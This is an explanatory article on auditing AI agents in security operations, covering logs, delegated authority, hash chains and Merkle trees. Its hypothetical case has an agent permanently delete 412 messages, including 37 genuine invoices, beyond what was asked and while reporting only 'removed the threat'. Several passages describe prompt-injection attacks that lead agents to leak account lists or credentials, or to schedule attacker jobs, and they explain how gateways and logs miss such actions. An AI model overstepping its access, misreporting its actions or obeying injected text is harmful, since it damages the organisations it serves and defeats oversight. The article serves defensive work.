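# Explaining what AI agents do in security operations: audit trails, stated reasons and human understanding

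## AI agents in security operations and the questions a deletion raises

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Part of this work is now done by AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling software tools over several steps. Agents in a SOC read alerts, search logs and judge whether an alarm is real, and some can also delete emails, cut a machine off from the network or disable an account. When such an action turns out badly, someone who was not there has to work out what happened from software records, the agent's own account, or both. The quality of these sources, and how well people can follow them, matters more as agents do more without asking for approval.

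### From alert to response

The work begins when detection software raises an alert, for example about a sign-in from an unusual country or a program that has started to encrypt files. An analyst triages the alert, which means deciding whether it deserves attention. If it does, the SOC investigates which account and machines are involved and when the activity began, then responds, for instance by resetting a password or removing a malicious email from every mailbox that received it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts triage, tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attackers.

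The main tools each record different information. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects logs from across the organisation, so an analyst can search in one place for what an account did last Tuesday. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software runs on laptops and servers. It records which program started which other program, and it can also act on the machine. The ticketing system records who took the alert, what they concluded and when they closed it. A reader needs both the ticket and the logs to see the conclusion and the events behind it.

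Security teams began using agents because there are too many alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a filter that judged 99 percent of alerts correctly would still pass about a hundred false alarms for every real attack. Analysts facing that many alerts start to skim by severity or suppress whole classes of alert. The other argument for agents is speed. Microsoft (2026) reports phishing activity that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes, while a comparable campaign a year earlier took about fourteen days. Microsoft sells such agents, so its figures should be treated with some caution, but the false-alarm arithmetic does not depend on any vendor.

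### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent through the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its requests. The harness sends the model its instructions, the alert and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run one function with particular arguments, such as searching the mail log for a certain sender over the last seven days. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes either another tool call or a final answer. The tools are mostly ordinary software. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as purpose-built and usually deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output.

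The trace is the step-by-step file or display of messages, tool calls and results. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Users often see only a summary of it. The harness, the program that carries out the actions, usually also records them in the log.

Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that follows this loop. By default it starts five minutes after an alert, to let late events arrive. It first checks whether the alert is plainly harmless and, if so, stops there. Otherwise it looks up file fingerprints and internet addresses in Google's threat database, and reconstructs which process launched which. It then assesses what is still missing, writes a new plan, runs further searches and repeats, which is what makes it an agent. It returns a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level and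 a short explanation. An average run takes 60 seconds, and no run lasts longer than 20 minutes.

Long before AI agents, security teams automated their work with playbooks, which are fixed scripts such as "if the attachment is on the blocklist, quarantine the message". Anyone can read a playbook beforehand and know what it will do with a given input. They can also explain any of its actions by pointing to a line of code and the input that triggered it. An agent's actions can't be explained this way, because each step can depend on how the model interpreted the results of the previous one, as when it chooses a second search after reading the results of the first. Two runs on the same alert may therefore take different steps. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, see an advantage in agents, since static playbooks run without any assessment of their consequences.

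In practice, the two kinds of automation run in sequence. After Microsoft's phishing agent classifies a reported email, an older investigation feature receives the verdict, finds similar messages and proposes their removal to an analyst. An explanation of why one email was removed may therefore have to cover the agent's classification, the rule that grouped the messages and the analyst's approval.

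### Sorting actions by consequence

What an agent may safely do alone depends largely on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it.

| Action | What it changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs, look up a file or address | Nothing in the systems under watch | No need |
| Close an alert as a false alarm | The alert's status | Reopen it, if someone notices |
| Isolate a machine | Its network connection | Reconnect it; the lost working time stays lost |
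| Disable an account | The user's ability to sign in | Enable it again |
| Quarantine or soft-delete an email | Where the email sits | Restore it while the system still keeps it |
| Permanently delete an email | Whether the email exists | Recovery by an administrator for a limited time, then nothing |

The product terms in the last two rows are less precise than they sound. According to Microsoft's *Remediate malicious email delivered in Office 365*, a soft delete moves the message to a hidden recovery folder, from which both the user and administrators can retrieve it. A hard delete purges the message, but administrators can still get it back through single-item recovery. The deletion is therefore "permanent" for the user immediately, but for administrators only once the retention period ends.

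Reversibility is also easy to leave out of a formula for ranking responses. Roy and Singh's prototype scores each response as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact. In a test case about a finance analyst's stolen password, isolating the workstation scored 0.599 (containment 0.92, impact 0.15) and disabling the account scored 0.498 (0.84 and 0.30). Both steps are easy to reverse, so the ranking does no harm here. But the formula has no separate term for reversibility, so a permanent deletion that contained a threat well could rank high. The design compensates for this by starting with dry runs, keeping rollback paths and sending high-impact plans to analysts. The prototype is a proof of concept, tested on 5,000 login events and a synthetic network of 50 nodes.

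### What deployed agents do alone

None of the main products requires approval for read-only work, and at least one also lets its agent close alerts without approval. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it classifies as false, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the threat as real. The agent needs permission to read security data and email and to manage alerts, but not the separate permission that Microsoft requires of anyone who approves the removal of email.

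I doubt, as others have, that closing an alert is the mildest action on the list, although it looks that way because it destroys nothing.

By Microsoft's count, more than 90 percent of the emails users report are harmless in most organisations, so the agent's most common decision is to dismiss the alert. When it dismisses a real attack, the alert leaves the queue and the attack continues.

Microsoft's overview of its investigation feature states that no mail is removed automatically, which is true only of the default settings. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, administrators can opt in to removal without approval for groups of messages that share a malicious file or link. According to Handsontek's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, the option also covers groups of messages that are merely similar,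 starting in December 2025 and again off by default. In the automated mode, soft deletion is the only available action, and groups of more than 10,000 messages still need a person's approval.

Other vendors set similar limits on what agents may do alone. In CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, the ready-made agents only inform and recommend, and customers choose which further actions run automatically and which need approval. Dropzone AI says customers can configure its agent to disable an account an attacker has just created. Google's containment agents are still in preview, and TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* describes pairing agents with fixed playbooks that keep high-impact actions under analysts' control.

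The newest products change which actions agents can take without human approval. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview feature, on by default, that applies temporary protections to vulnerable systems and acts autonomously during an attack. Microsoft's Guardian Agents, which watch over other agents, can recommend containment or apply it, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that higher-impact actions "can require" verified human approval. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports a firmer requirement for Microsoft's wider Perception platform, where playbooks may start by themselves but teams must approve high-impact actions. The extent of human control therefore depends largely on what a customer counts as high-impact. Defaults are also weak evidence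 of how these products are used in practice, since customers can change most of them.

### A constructed case: 412 deleted messages

In this hypothetical case, an employee reports a phishing message that poses as an overdue invoice, and an analyst tells an agent to remove it. A few minutes later, the agent reports that it has removed the threat. In fact, it has permanently deleted 412 messages from 230 mailboxes. Of those messages, 375 were copies or variants of the phishing message, and the other 37 were genuine invoices from suppliers.

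Microsoft's automated removal only soft-deletes messages, so it could not have produced this result. The organisation in the example built or configured the agent itself and gave it permission to delete permanently. Deleting 412 messages is not unusual in scale. Security staff using Microsoft's mail search can select up to 200,000 messages with one query, and a limit of 10,000 would not have prevented this deletion.

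A proper answer to the question "What did the agent do?" lists the messages, the mailboxes and the outcome of each deletion, because "removed the threat" could describe one deletion or 412. Even the recorded outcome can mislead. Microsoft's mail system counts a removal as successful if the message is no longer in its original folder afterwards, which doesn't quite prove that the removal moved it.

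On whose authority did the agent act? The analyst asked for the removal of "it", which could mean one email or the whole campaign. The agent's permissions allowed far more than either reading required, but they do not show what the analyst told it to do. Microsoft lets customers run its triage agent under the agent's own identity, which it recommends, or under an existing user account. If the agent uses an existing account, a log that lists only account names may not distinguish it from a person. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes Microsoft's 2026 threat report: "No environment should ever have an agent without a human to answer for it." As Mondaq points out, putting a person's name in an inventory does not settle what that person needs in order to answer for the agent.

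The deletion raises the question of what evidence the model had. The contents of the 37 invoices would have shown that they were genuine, but the model may not have received those contents. Its input may have been 412 full messages, 412 subject lines, or the first page of a long list.

The agent could have deleted the emails for several reasons. Its search may have been too broad, or the model may have taken "it" to mean anything resembling the reported message. A sentence hidden in one of the emails may have redirected the agent. The deletion tool may also have purged messages by default, even though its description suggested something milder. Each of these causes would produce the same 412 deletions, but each would need a different fix.

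The last question logically is whether anyone can undo the deletion, but it is the most urgent because the retention period is already running. Users cannot recover the invoices, though administrators may still be able to.

### Record, cause and justification

People use the word "explanation" for three different answers to these questions, and much confusion about agents comes from accepting one in place of another.

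A record can show that the harness ran a deletion on 412 message identifiers at a certain time and that the mail system returned a success code. It can be complete and correct without showing the reason for the deletion.

A cause is whatever made the difference to the decision. Suppose the search tool displayed only the first 50 matches, all of them phishing, and the model treated these as typical of the rest. If the agent would have kept the invoices after seeing the full list, the shortened display is part of the cause. To find this out, someone has to change the display, run the agent again, probably many times, and compare the results, because the trace alone doesn't show what the agent would have done with the full list. The shortened display isn't a good reason for deleting an invoice, but it may be what an engineer needs to know.

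A justification is a reason why the action was right, given the evidence and the organisation's rules. One example is "Every message contained the malicious link." This is false of the 37 invoices. It may be true of the other 375, but it played no part in the agent's decision if the agent matched on subject lines and never looked at the links. A decision can therefore have a sound justification that the agent never used, and the next decision made the same way may have no justification at all.

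Analysts have uses for all three. Raff and colleagues write that analysts demand clear reasoning to cope with false alarms, develop remedies quickly and understand how something went wrong. Coping with false alarms mainly requires a justification that an analyst can check, developing remedies requires a record, and understanding what went wrong requires a cause. Products tend to present the three as one thing. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, comes with a view of the steps that preceded its verdict, which Microsoft describes as showing the logic behind the classification. The steps are a record, but calling them the logic is a claim about what caused the verdict, and that claim needs separate evidence.

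## How an agent's actions are recorded

When the agent in the invoice case deletes 412 messages, its request passes through several pieces of software, most of which can keep a log. The request starts at the harness. If the organisation has a gateway between its agents and their tools, the gateway checks the request and forwards it. The operating system on the agent's machine opens a network connection, the identity provider (the service that handles sign-ins) supplies a credential, and the mail system deletes the messages. An investigator will usually need more than one of these logs, because the log that contains the analyst's instruction rarely shows which messages were deleted.

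### Where one deletion leaves traces

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The analyst's instruction, the text sent to the model, the model's reply, the tool call and its result | Whatever a tool or script does beyond the result it returns |
| Gateway | The agent, the user, the tool, its arguments and the decision to allow or block the call | Steps inside the harness, and calls that take another route |
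| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections on the agent's machine | The instruction, and events on the mail provider's servers |
| Identity provider | Which account or application obtained a credential, and when | What the holder did with the credential |
| Mail system | The messages, the mailboxes, the time and the account behind the request | The instruction, and the steps that led to the request |

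The harness log usually has the most detail, since it holds the analyst's instruction next to the model's reply, but it doesn't show what happens inside a tool. If the model writes a script that deletes messages in a loop, the harness may record only that a script ran and succeeded. The log may also be easy to alter. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write a simple text file in JSON format, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

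*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For each request, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a separate policy engine, then logs the call with the engine's decision. The arguments matter more than the tool's name, since the same deletion tool can remove one email or 412. The gateway also keeps a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of each tool's description at the time someone approved the tool. If the deletion tool purged messages but its description described a milder action, the hash would help to establish which description the model had received.

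*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, acknowledges that a gateway misses planning and tool work inside the application, as well as any call that bypasses it. A gateway may also check each call in isolation, so an agent that deletes 412 messages through 412 separate calls could pass every check. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on single calls from checks on a run's history, which can enforce a rule across several calls only if the monitor observes those calls.

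The mail system's log is the strongest evidence that the messages are gone, because the deletion took place in that system. It is also an outside record, a log of the same run written by something other than the harness, so a gap in the harness log does not affect it. But it would show only that one account deleted 412 messages within a short time. The identity provider's log adds when and how that account obtained its credential, which helps if someone suspects an intruder, but it has no entries for individual messages.

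### What the operating system adds

An agent with access to a command line can start programs that never appear in the harness log. The kernel, the core of the operating system that handles files, programs and network connections, can still record them, and on Linux the audit service auditd logs these events. *Right to History* (2026) points out that auditd records the opening of a file or the start of a program but cannot link either to a particular action by a particular agent. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes to solve this by passing a stable identifier from the agent into every tool process and log.

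*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links an agent's exchanges with its model to its actions on the machine, without changes to the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. One probe reads the traffic between the harness and the model just before encryption and just after decryption. Another logs what the agent does on the machine, along with every program it starts. AgentSight then matches model replies to later events using three signals: which program started which, whether the event followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, address or command from the reply appears in the event. A second language model reads the combined trace and writes an assessment.

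In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the full sequence from the web page visit to the transfer and merged 521 events into 37, which the second model rated as a likely attack. Over three coding tasks with three runs each, AgentSight slowed the work by an average of 2.9 percent, with a range of 0.4 to 4.9 percent.

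This kind of matching fails when an action takes effect later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to schedule an hourly job. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the job, which opens a connection to the attacker. The agent did not start the scheduler, and the time window has closed, so AgentSight cannot link the connection to the agent. AgentLoupe instead gives each new prompt a label and passes it to the programs, files and connections that the agent touches. The scheduler picks up the label when it opens the job's file.

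In a trial of this attack, the label led from the connection back to the original request. The slowdown on three coding tasks was 4.5 to 8 percent. The evidence that the links are correct is thin, consisting of two case studies. Bao and colleagues did not measure how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss the attacks, but they did not run both tools on them.

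*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows an agent's influence through files, with a slowdown of 0.2 to 3.5 percent. Its model covers six operations: running a program, copying a process, ending a process, and reading, writing or renaming a file. It leaves out deleting a file, which is a serious omission for explaining what an agent did.

These tools would add little in the invoice case, because the messages sat on the mail provider's servers and kernel records from the agent's machine would mostly show a connection to the mail service. Kernel records would be more useful if the agent had deleted files on an employee's laptop or run its own script there. The published tests were also run on Linux, mostly with coding agents, while many of the machines a SOC protects run Windows, which has its own event logs.

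### The log entry, field by field

An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone who was not present establish what happened, who did it and with what authority. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. In the invoice case, the investigator does the auditing the next morning, but can succeed only if the organisation's software logged the necessary evidence the day before.

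A useful entry for the deletion might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value in the invoice case | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Session 7F31, step 6, 14:07:22 UTC | Groups the steps of one run and puts them in order |
| Model and version | Exact model release, plus versions of the standing instructions and tool descriptions | Lets an engineer rerun the same configuration |
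| Instruction | "Please remove it", with the identifier of the reported email | Shows what the analyst asked for, including the ambiguity |
| Tool and arguments | Delete messages; 412 message identifiers; mode: permanent | Defines the action |
| Credential | The agent's own account, acting for analyst A, with deletion rights in all mailboxes | Shows whose authority the call used |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 12, version 3 | Shows which check ran and what it decided |
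| Approver | None; rule 12 requires no approval | Separates "no one approved" from "no one recorded it" |
| Result | 412 success codes, no errors, 230 mailboxes | Shows what the mail system reported back |
| Earlier steps | Step 5, the search: its full output and the part the model received | Shows what evidence the model had |

The last field is the most likely to be missing, and it bears directly on the cause. If the model received only the first 50 of the 412 matches, an entry with just the full output would make it look as if the model had read the 37 invoices when it had not.

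Recording the arguments passed to a tool takes similar care. A tool might accept a search query, such as "delete everything with 'overdue invoice' in the subject line", rather than a list of identifiers. A log entry containing this query is accurate, but running the query again after the deletion won't show which messages were deleted.

Nian and colleagues use two measures to distinguish logs that omit actions from logs that omit details. Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields the log keeps for each recorded action, averaged over those actions. Suppose a run has ten policy-relevant actions and an investigator needs eight fields for each. A log that lists all ten but keeps only the tool's name and the time may look complete on a dashboard, but it has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity of 2/8, or 0.25.

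A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. For example, checking the record against the rule "a person must approve every permanent deletion" has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record has too little information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule needs a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, the outcome is always undecidable, however many events the log holds. A team should therefore write its deletion rules first and use them to decide which fields to record.

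A single log entry can also hide the steps that led to an action. In an example from the same paper, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log records only the final email, the action looks routine. The blocked attempt and the approval need their own entries. A phase in which nothing notable happened needs one too, because otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether an approval step never ran or the software failed to log it.

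Some of the information an investigator needs comes from before the agent's run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological, tamper-evident record of a model's whole life, from training data to deployment and monitoring. Approvals, waivers and sign-offs, which organisations often leave in email threads, are recorded as separate events with their reasons and scope. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank must find out which model version and prompt templates were live that day and who had approved them.

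Nian and colleagues object that this scheme records the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, but not tool calls, retries or approvals during a run. The objection is fair, but explaining the invoice case requires both kinds of record. The run's log shows that the agent had permission to permanently delete messages from every mailbox. Only the scheme's older record can show who granted that permission, perhaps months earlier, and for what purpose.

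### Trace identifiers and OpenTelemetry

An investigator can find the entries from one run across the five logs by their trace identifier, a number that the software attaches to every record from that run. The software records each operation in the run, such as a model call or a tool call, as a span with its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that started it. It can then use these identifiers to draw a tree, with the agent's run at the top and the search and the deletion as branches.

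The tree shows which operation started which, but not which results each operation used. In the invoice case, the search and the deletion would be neighbouring branches, and the tree would not show that the deletion took its 412 identifiers from the search. Nian and colleagues note that anyone reading a trace has to infer such dependencies. The log entry above therefore has a separate field for earlier steps.

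The identifier also has to be passed from one system to the next. The harness can include it in the request to the gateway, and the gateway can forward it to the mail system, but this helps only if the mail system stores it. Otherwise, the investigator has to match entries by account, time and message identifier, which works well for an unusual burst of 412 deletions but less well for a single deletion by a busy account.

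OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is working on shared names for these records. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent runs, planning steps, tool execution and calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Shared names could let a SOC search the traces of agents from different vendors with one query.

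The conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers of the old documentation to a separate repository. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, on 21 August, the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. Greptime's (2026) release history lists a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider in version 1.37, the addition of MCP in 1.39 and a requirement in 1.41 that the span for a tool call include the tool's name. A saved search that uses an old field name may miss newer records without warning, so teams need to note which version each agent follows.

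A log entry like the one above requires more than adopting the conventions, because the agent's software must also emit the spans. The event that carries chat history, inputs and outputs is off by default, so a trace may show that a deletion tool ran but omit the instruction that led to it. Wang's list of agent operations doesn't include approvals or policy decisions, so teams may have to add these as custom fields.

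### Whose name appears in the log

A mail system can record only the identity attached to the credential it receives, so an agent that signs in with the analyst's account appears in the log as the analyst. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a coding agent, running with its developer's privileges, reads a software issue that contains hidden instructions. The agent leaks the developer's cloud credentials and deletes the project's history, while the logs show only a series of apparently legitimate tool calls. The same mechanism applies to a SOC agent that reads emails from attackers.

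Giving the agent its own account, which Microsoft recommends for its triage agent, solves part of the problem. The log now shows that software deleted the messages, and the SOC can disable the agent without locking out an analyst. But the mail log no longer names the analyst, so if twenty analysts use the same agent, it doesn't show which of them asked for the deletion. The agent may also have broader rights than the person asking, so that an analyst who isn't allowed to delete mail permanently can have the agent do it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

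A delegated token is a credential that names both the agent and the person it acts for. It can also carry limits, such as one type of action, a list of mailboxes or an expiry time. If the mail system accepts such tokens and records both names, its log can show that the agent deleted the messages on behalf of analyst A. Nian and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by South and colleagues (2025), which adds signatures and machine-readable limits, but point out that it covers only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run.

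Chains of authority often include more than two names. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish five layers: the human user, the organisation that configures the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool or system that carries out the request. They argue that the software should check authority at every tool call, because a valid credential doesn't establish that the action is part of the delegated task. In a SOC, the human layer can be empty because an alert may start the agent without an analyst. The authority then comes from the organisation, and the log should name the person or team that set up the trigger.

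Even a complete chain of authority does not show what influenced the agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it went. A mailbox belongs in both, because the agent acts on it and also reads text from it that an attacker may have written. If a hidden sentence in one email caused the 412 deletions, the authority graph would look normal. An investigator would need the content graph to see that the email had reached the model before the deletions.

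### What to save before deleting

Most evidence about an agent's run can be collected on request as long as the logs survive, but evidence about deleted items must be collected before the deletion removes its source. Nian and colleagues note more generally that later analysis cannot recover a field that no record captured and that left no trace elsewhere. The harness or gateway should save three things before it sends a deletion call.

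The most basic record is the item list, which should give each message's identifier, mailbox, folder, sender, subject and arrival time. The software should run the search once, save the result, and then delete exactly the messages on the list. If it runs the search again when deleting, a message that arrived in between may be deleted without appearing on the list. In the invoice case, the senders and subjects alone might be enough to pick out the 37 genuine invoices.

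The software should also save content hashes. Identical files have the same hash, and a changed file will almost certainly have a different one. If a supplier resends an invoice, the SOC can compare the hashes to confirm that it is the document the agent deleted. The software should hash the attachment and message text separately, because copies of the same email carry different delivery information in each mailbox, which would change a hash of the whole message. A hash can't restore deleted content, and it can't show whether a message was genuine unless someone has another copy.

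The last measure is the restore point, which is either a copy of the messages or a hold that stops the mail system from purging them. Only this measure can return the invoices to their recipients. It also preserves evidence for the investigation, since anyone rerunning the agent with a longer search display needs the original messages. The log entry should include the restore point's location and expiry date.

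### Tests of cost and recovery

One objection is that such records are too slow or too expensive to keep. *Auditable Agents* addresses it with three sets of evidence on public agent code, the overhead of checking calls as they happen, and recovery when logs are missing.

The study of public code drew on a scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan used Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for known types of weakness. It produced 617 security findings, with 269 rated as critical and 134 as most certain. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues use these findings as indirect evidence about logging, which the scan did not measure. They reason that a system with unchecked tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

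The raw count of 617 is a weak basis for the paper's claim of a lower bound, because it may include many false alarms. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms. Most of those findings reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plugins, so the rate may differ for the six projects.

Aegis is a checkpoint between the model's tool call and its execution. It extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies the organisation's rules and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed record of each call with the arguments, output, time and decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. This is negligible compared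 with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond, but it does not include the time a person takes to decide on a held call.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). The small attack set is weak evidence of how Aegis would perform against attackers who know its rules. For record-keeping, the more important gap is that Aegis recorded the program that made each call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call.

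The recovery experiments tested what an investigator can still establish when the logs are gone. The method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of the text units to the right agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, attribution accuracy was only 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for other methods.

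This is of limited use for a deletion, because the pattern has to be in place before the agents write anything and survives only in text. It might help to show which of several agents wrote a false closing note on a ticket, but it cannot recover the identifiers of 412 deleted messages. Nian and colleagues say that recovery is no substitute for good logging. They also acknowledge that all three tools are their own, that they studied no commercial systems, and that they have not fully audited a deployed agent. The case for low-overhead recording is reasonable, but it rests on one group's measurements.

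### The privacy cost of complete logs

A complete record of the invoice case would contain the text of every email the model read. Those emails could include suppliers' bank details, an employee's medical appointment or a password that someone sent to a colleague. The restore point would hold the same material for another period, and AgentSight and AgentLoupe would create further copies because they read the model's traffic unencrypted. A SOC that logs everything creates a new collection of sensitive data that attackers would want.

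*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* concludes that logging must be selective and that organisations must control who reads the logs. Existing tools for selective logging can remove information that an investigation needs. For example, TrueFoundry's gateway can leave inputs and outputs out of the traces it exports while keeping response times and the model's name. This is enough for monitoring performance, but in the invoice case the exported trace could omit the analyst's instruction. Nian and colleagues suggest reducing exposure through redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but say they have not established which of these keep enough detail for an audit.

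A reasonable compromise is to split the record. The main log, which many analysts may need to read, can hold identifiers, hashes, the policy decision and the approver. Message contents and the text sent to the model can go into a separate store with few readers, a log of who opened what, and an earlier deletion date. The hashes also need some protection, because anyone who can guess a short message, such as a four-digit code, can confirm the guess by computing its hash and comparing it with the logged one. Once the text the model read is deleted, no one can check whether a sentence in one of the emails redirected the agent.

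## Whether the record can be trusted

An investigator can rely on the log of the 412 deletions only if it was accurate and complete when the harness wrote it and nobody has altered it since. Cryptographic seals are good at detecting later alterations, but they can't detect the harness's own errors and omissions. Finding those requires a second account of the run, written by other software.

### Hash chains

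A hash stored next to a log entry gives little protection by itself, because anyone who can edit the entry can also compute a new hash. A hash chain makes an edit harder to hide by feeding the previous hash into each new one:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0. Three entries from the invoice case might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

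| Entry | Content | Hash computed from | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_1 | Search for "overdue invoice": 412 matches | h_0 and e_1 | h_1 = 5c1e |
| e_2 | Delete 412 messages, mode: permanent | h_1 and e_2 | h_2 = a907 |
| e_3 | Result: 412 success codes | h_2 and e_3 | h_3 = 32fd |

To verify the log, a program recomputes each hash from the entry and the stored hash before it, then compares the result with the stored value. Suppose someone wants to hide that the deletion was permanent and changes "permanent" to "soft" in the second entry:

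| Change to the log | Check on e_1 | Check on e_2 | Check on e_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit e_2 only | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Edit e_2 and recompute h_2 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Edit e_2 and recompute h_2 and h_3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Remove e_3 | Passes | Passes | Nothing left to check |

Editing e_2 alone fails because the new text no longer produces a907. Recomputing h_2 repairs that check but breaks the next one, since h_3 depends on the old h_2. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from the edit onwards, which takes a computer almost no time. They can also delete entries from the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid, shorter chain.

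The audit log in *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds a running number to each row, so its verifier can distinguish a missing row from an edited one. A privileged user could still rewrite the whole table, and only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would expose the change.

### Signatures, timestamps and anchors

With digital signatures, the logging software signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who edits e_2 can recompute the hashes but can't sign them, provided the secret key is out of reach. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) therefore keeps the log store and the signing key out of reach of the tools that the agent can call. But the organisation running the agent still holds the key and could sign a new version of the whole log. Signatures also don't reveal entries deleted from the end of the log, because the remaining entries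 still have valid signatures.

A trusted timestamp comes from a separate service, which signs a hash together with the time the hash arrived. If the SOC sends h_3 to such a service at 14:10, it can later prove that the three entries existed by then. A log rewritten the next morning would have a different h_3, and an honest service would not issue a backdated timestamp for it. But whoever rewrote the log could also delete the old timestamp, so someone else should hold a copy.

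Anchoring means putting the latest hash where the log's owner can't change it, for example with an outside auditor or in a public log. An auditor who holds h_3 will notice both a rewritten chain and a missing end, because neither leads to h_3. Entries written since the last anchor aren't protected, so the time between anchors determines how much someone could still rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the same organisation may expose tampering but still requires trust in that organisation.

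### Merkle trees

With a plain chain, an auditor checking one entry against an anchor needs everything between the two. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs much less. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, the root is H(H(a || b) || H(c || d)), where a to d are the hashes of the entries.

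To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the log's keeper gives the auditor that entry, the hash d and the combined hash H(a || b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a || b), and compares the outcome with the anchored root. Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof is about 20 hashes long, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The auditor sees none of the other entries, which is useful when they contain other people's email.

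Merkle trees are widely used for the certificates that identify websites. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains how a public log of certificates can use them to prove that its current version still contains everything in an earlier one. Someone who holds the log's signed timestamp for a certificate can also request proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't supply it, that is evidence that the log isn't working correctly. These checks protect only certificates that someone submitted to the log.

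### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these techniques in one system for agents. For each tool call, the recorder stores much the same fields as the log entry for the invoice deletion, but it stores the model's proposed action separately from the command that ran. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning text, because that text varies between models and may be private, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

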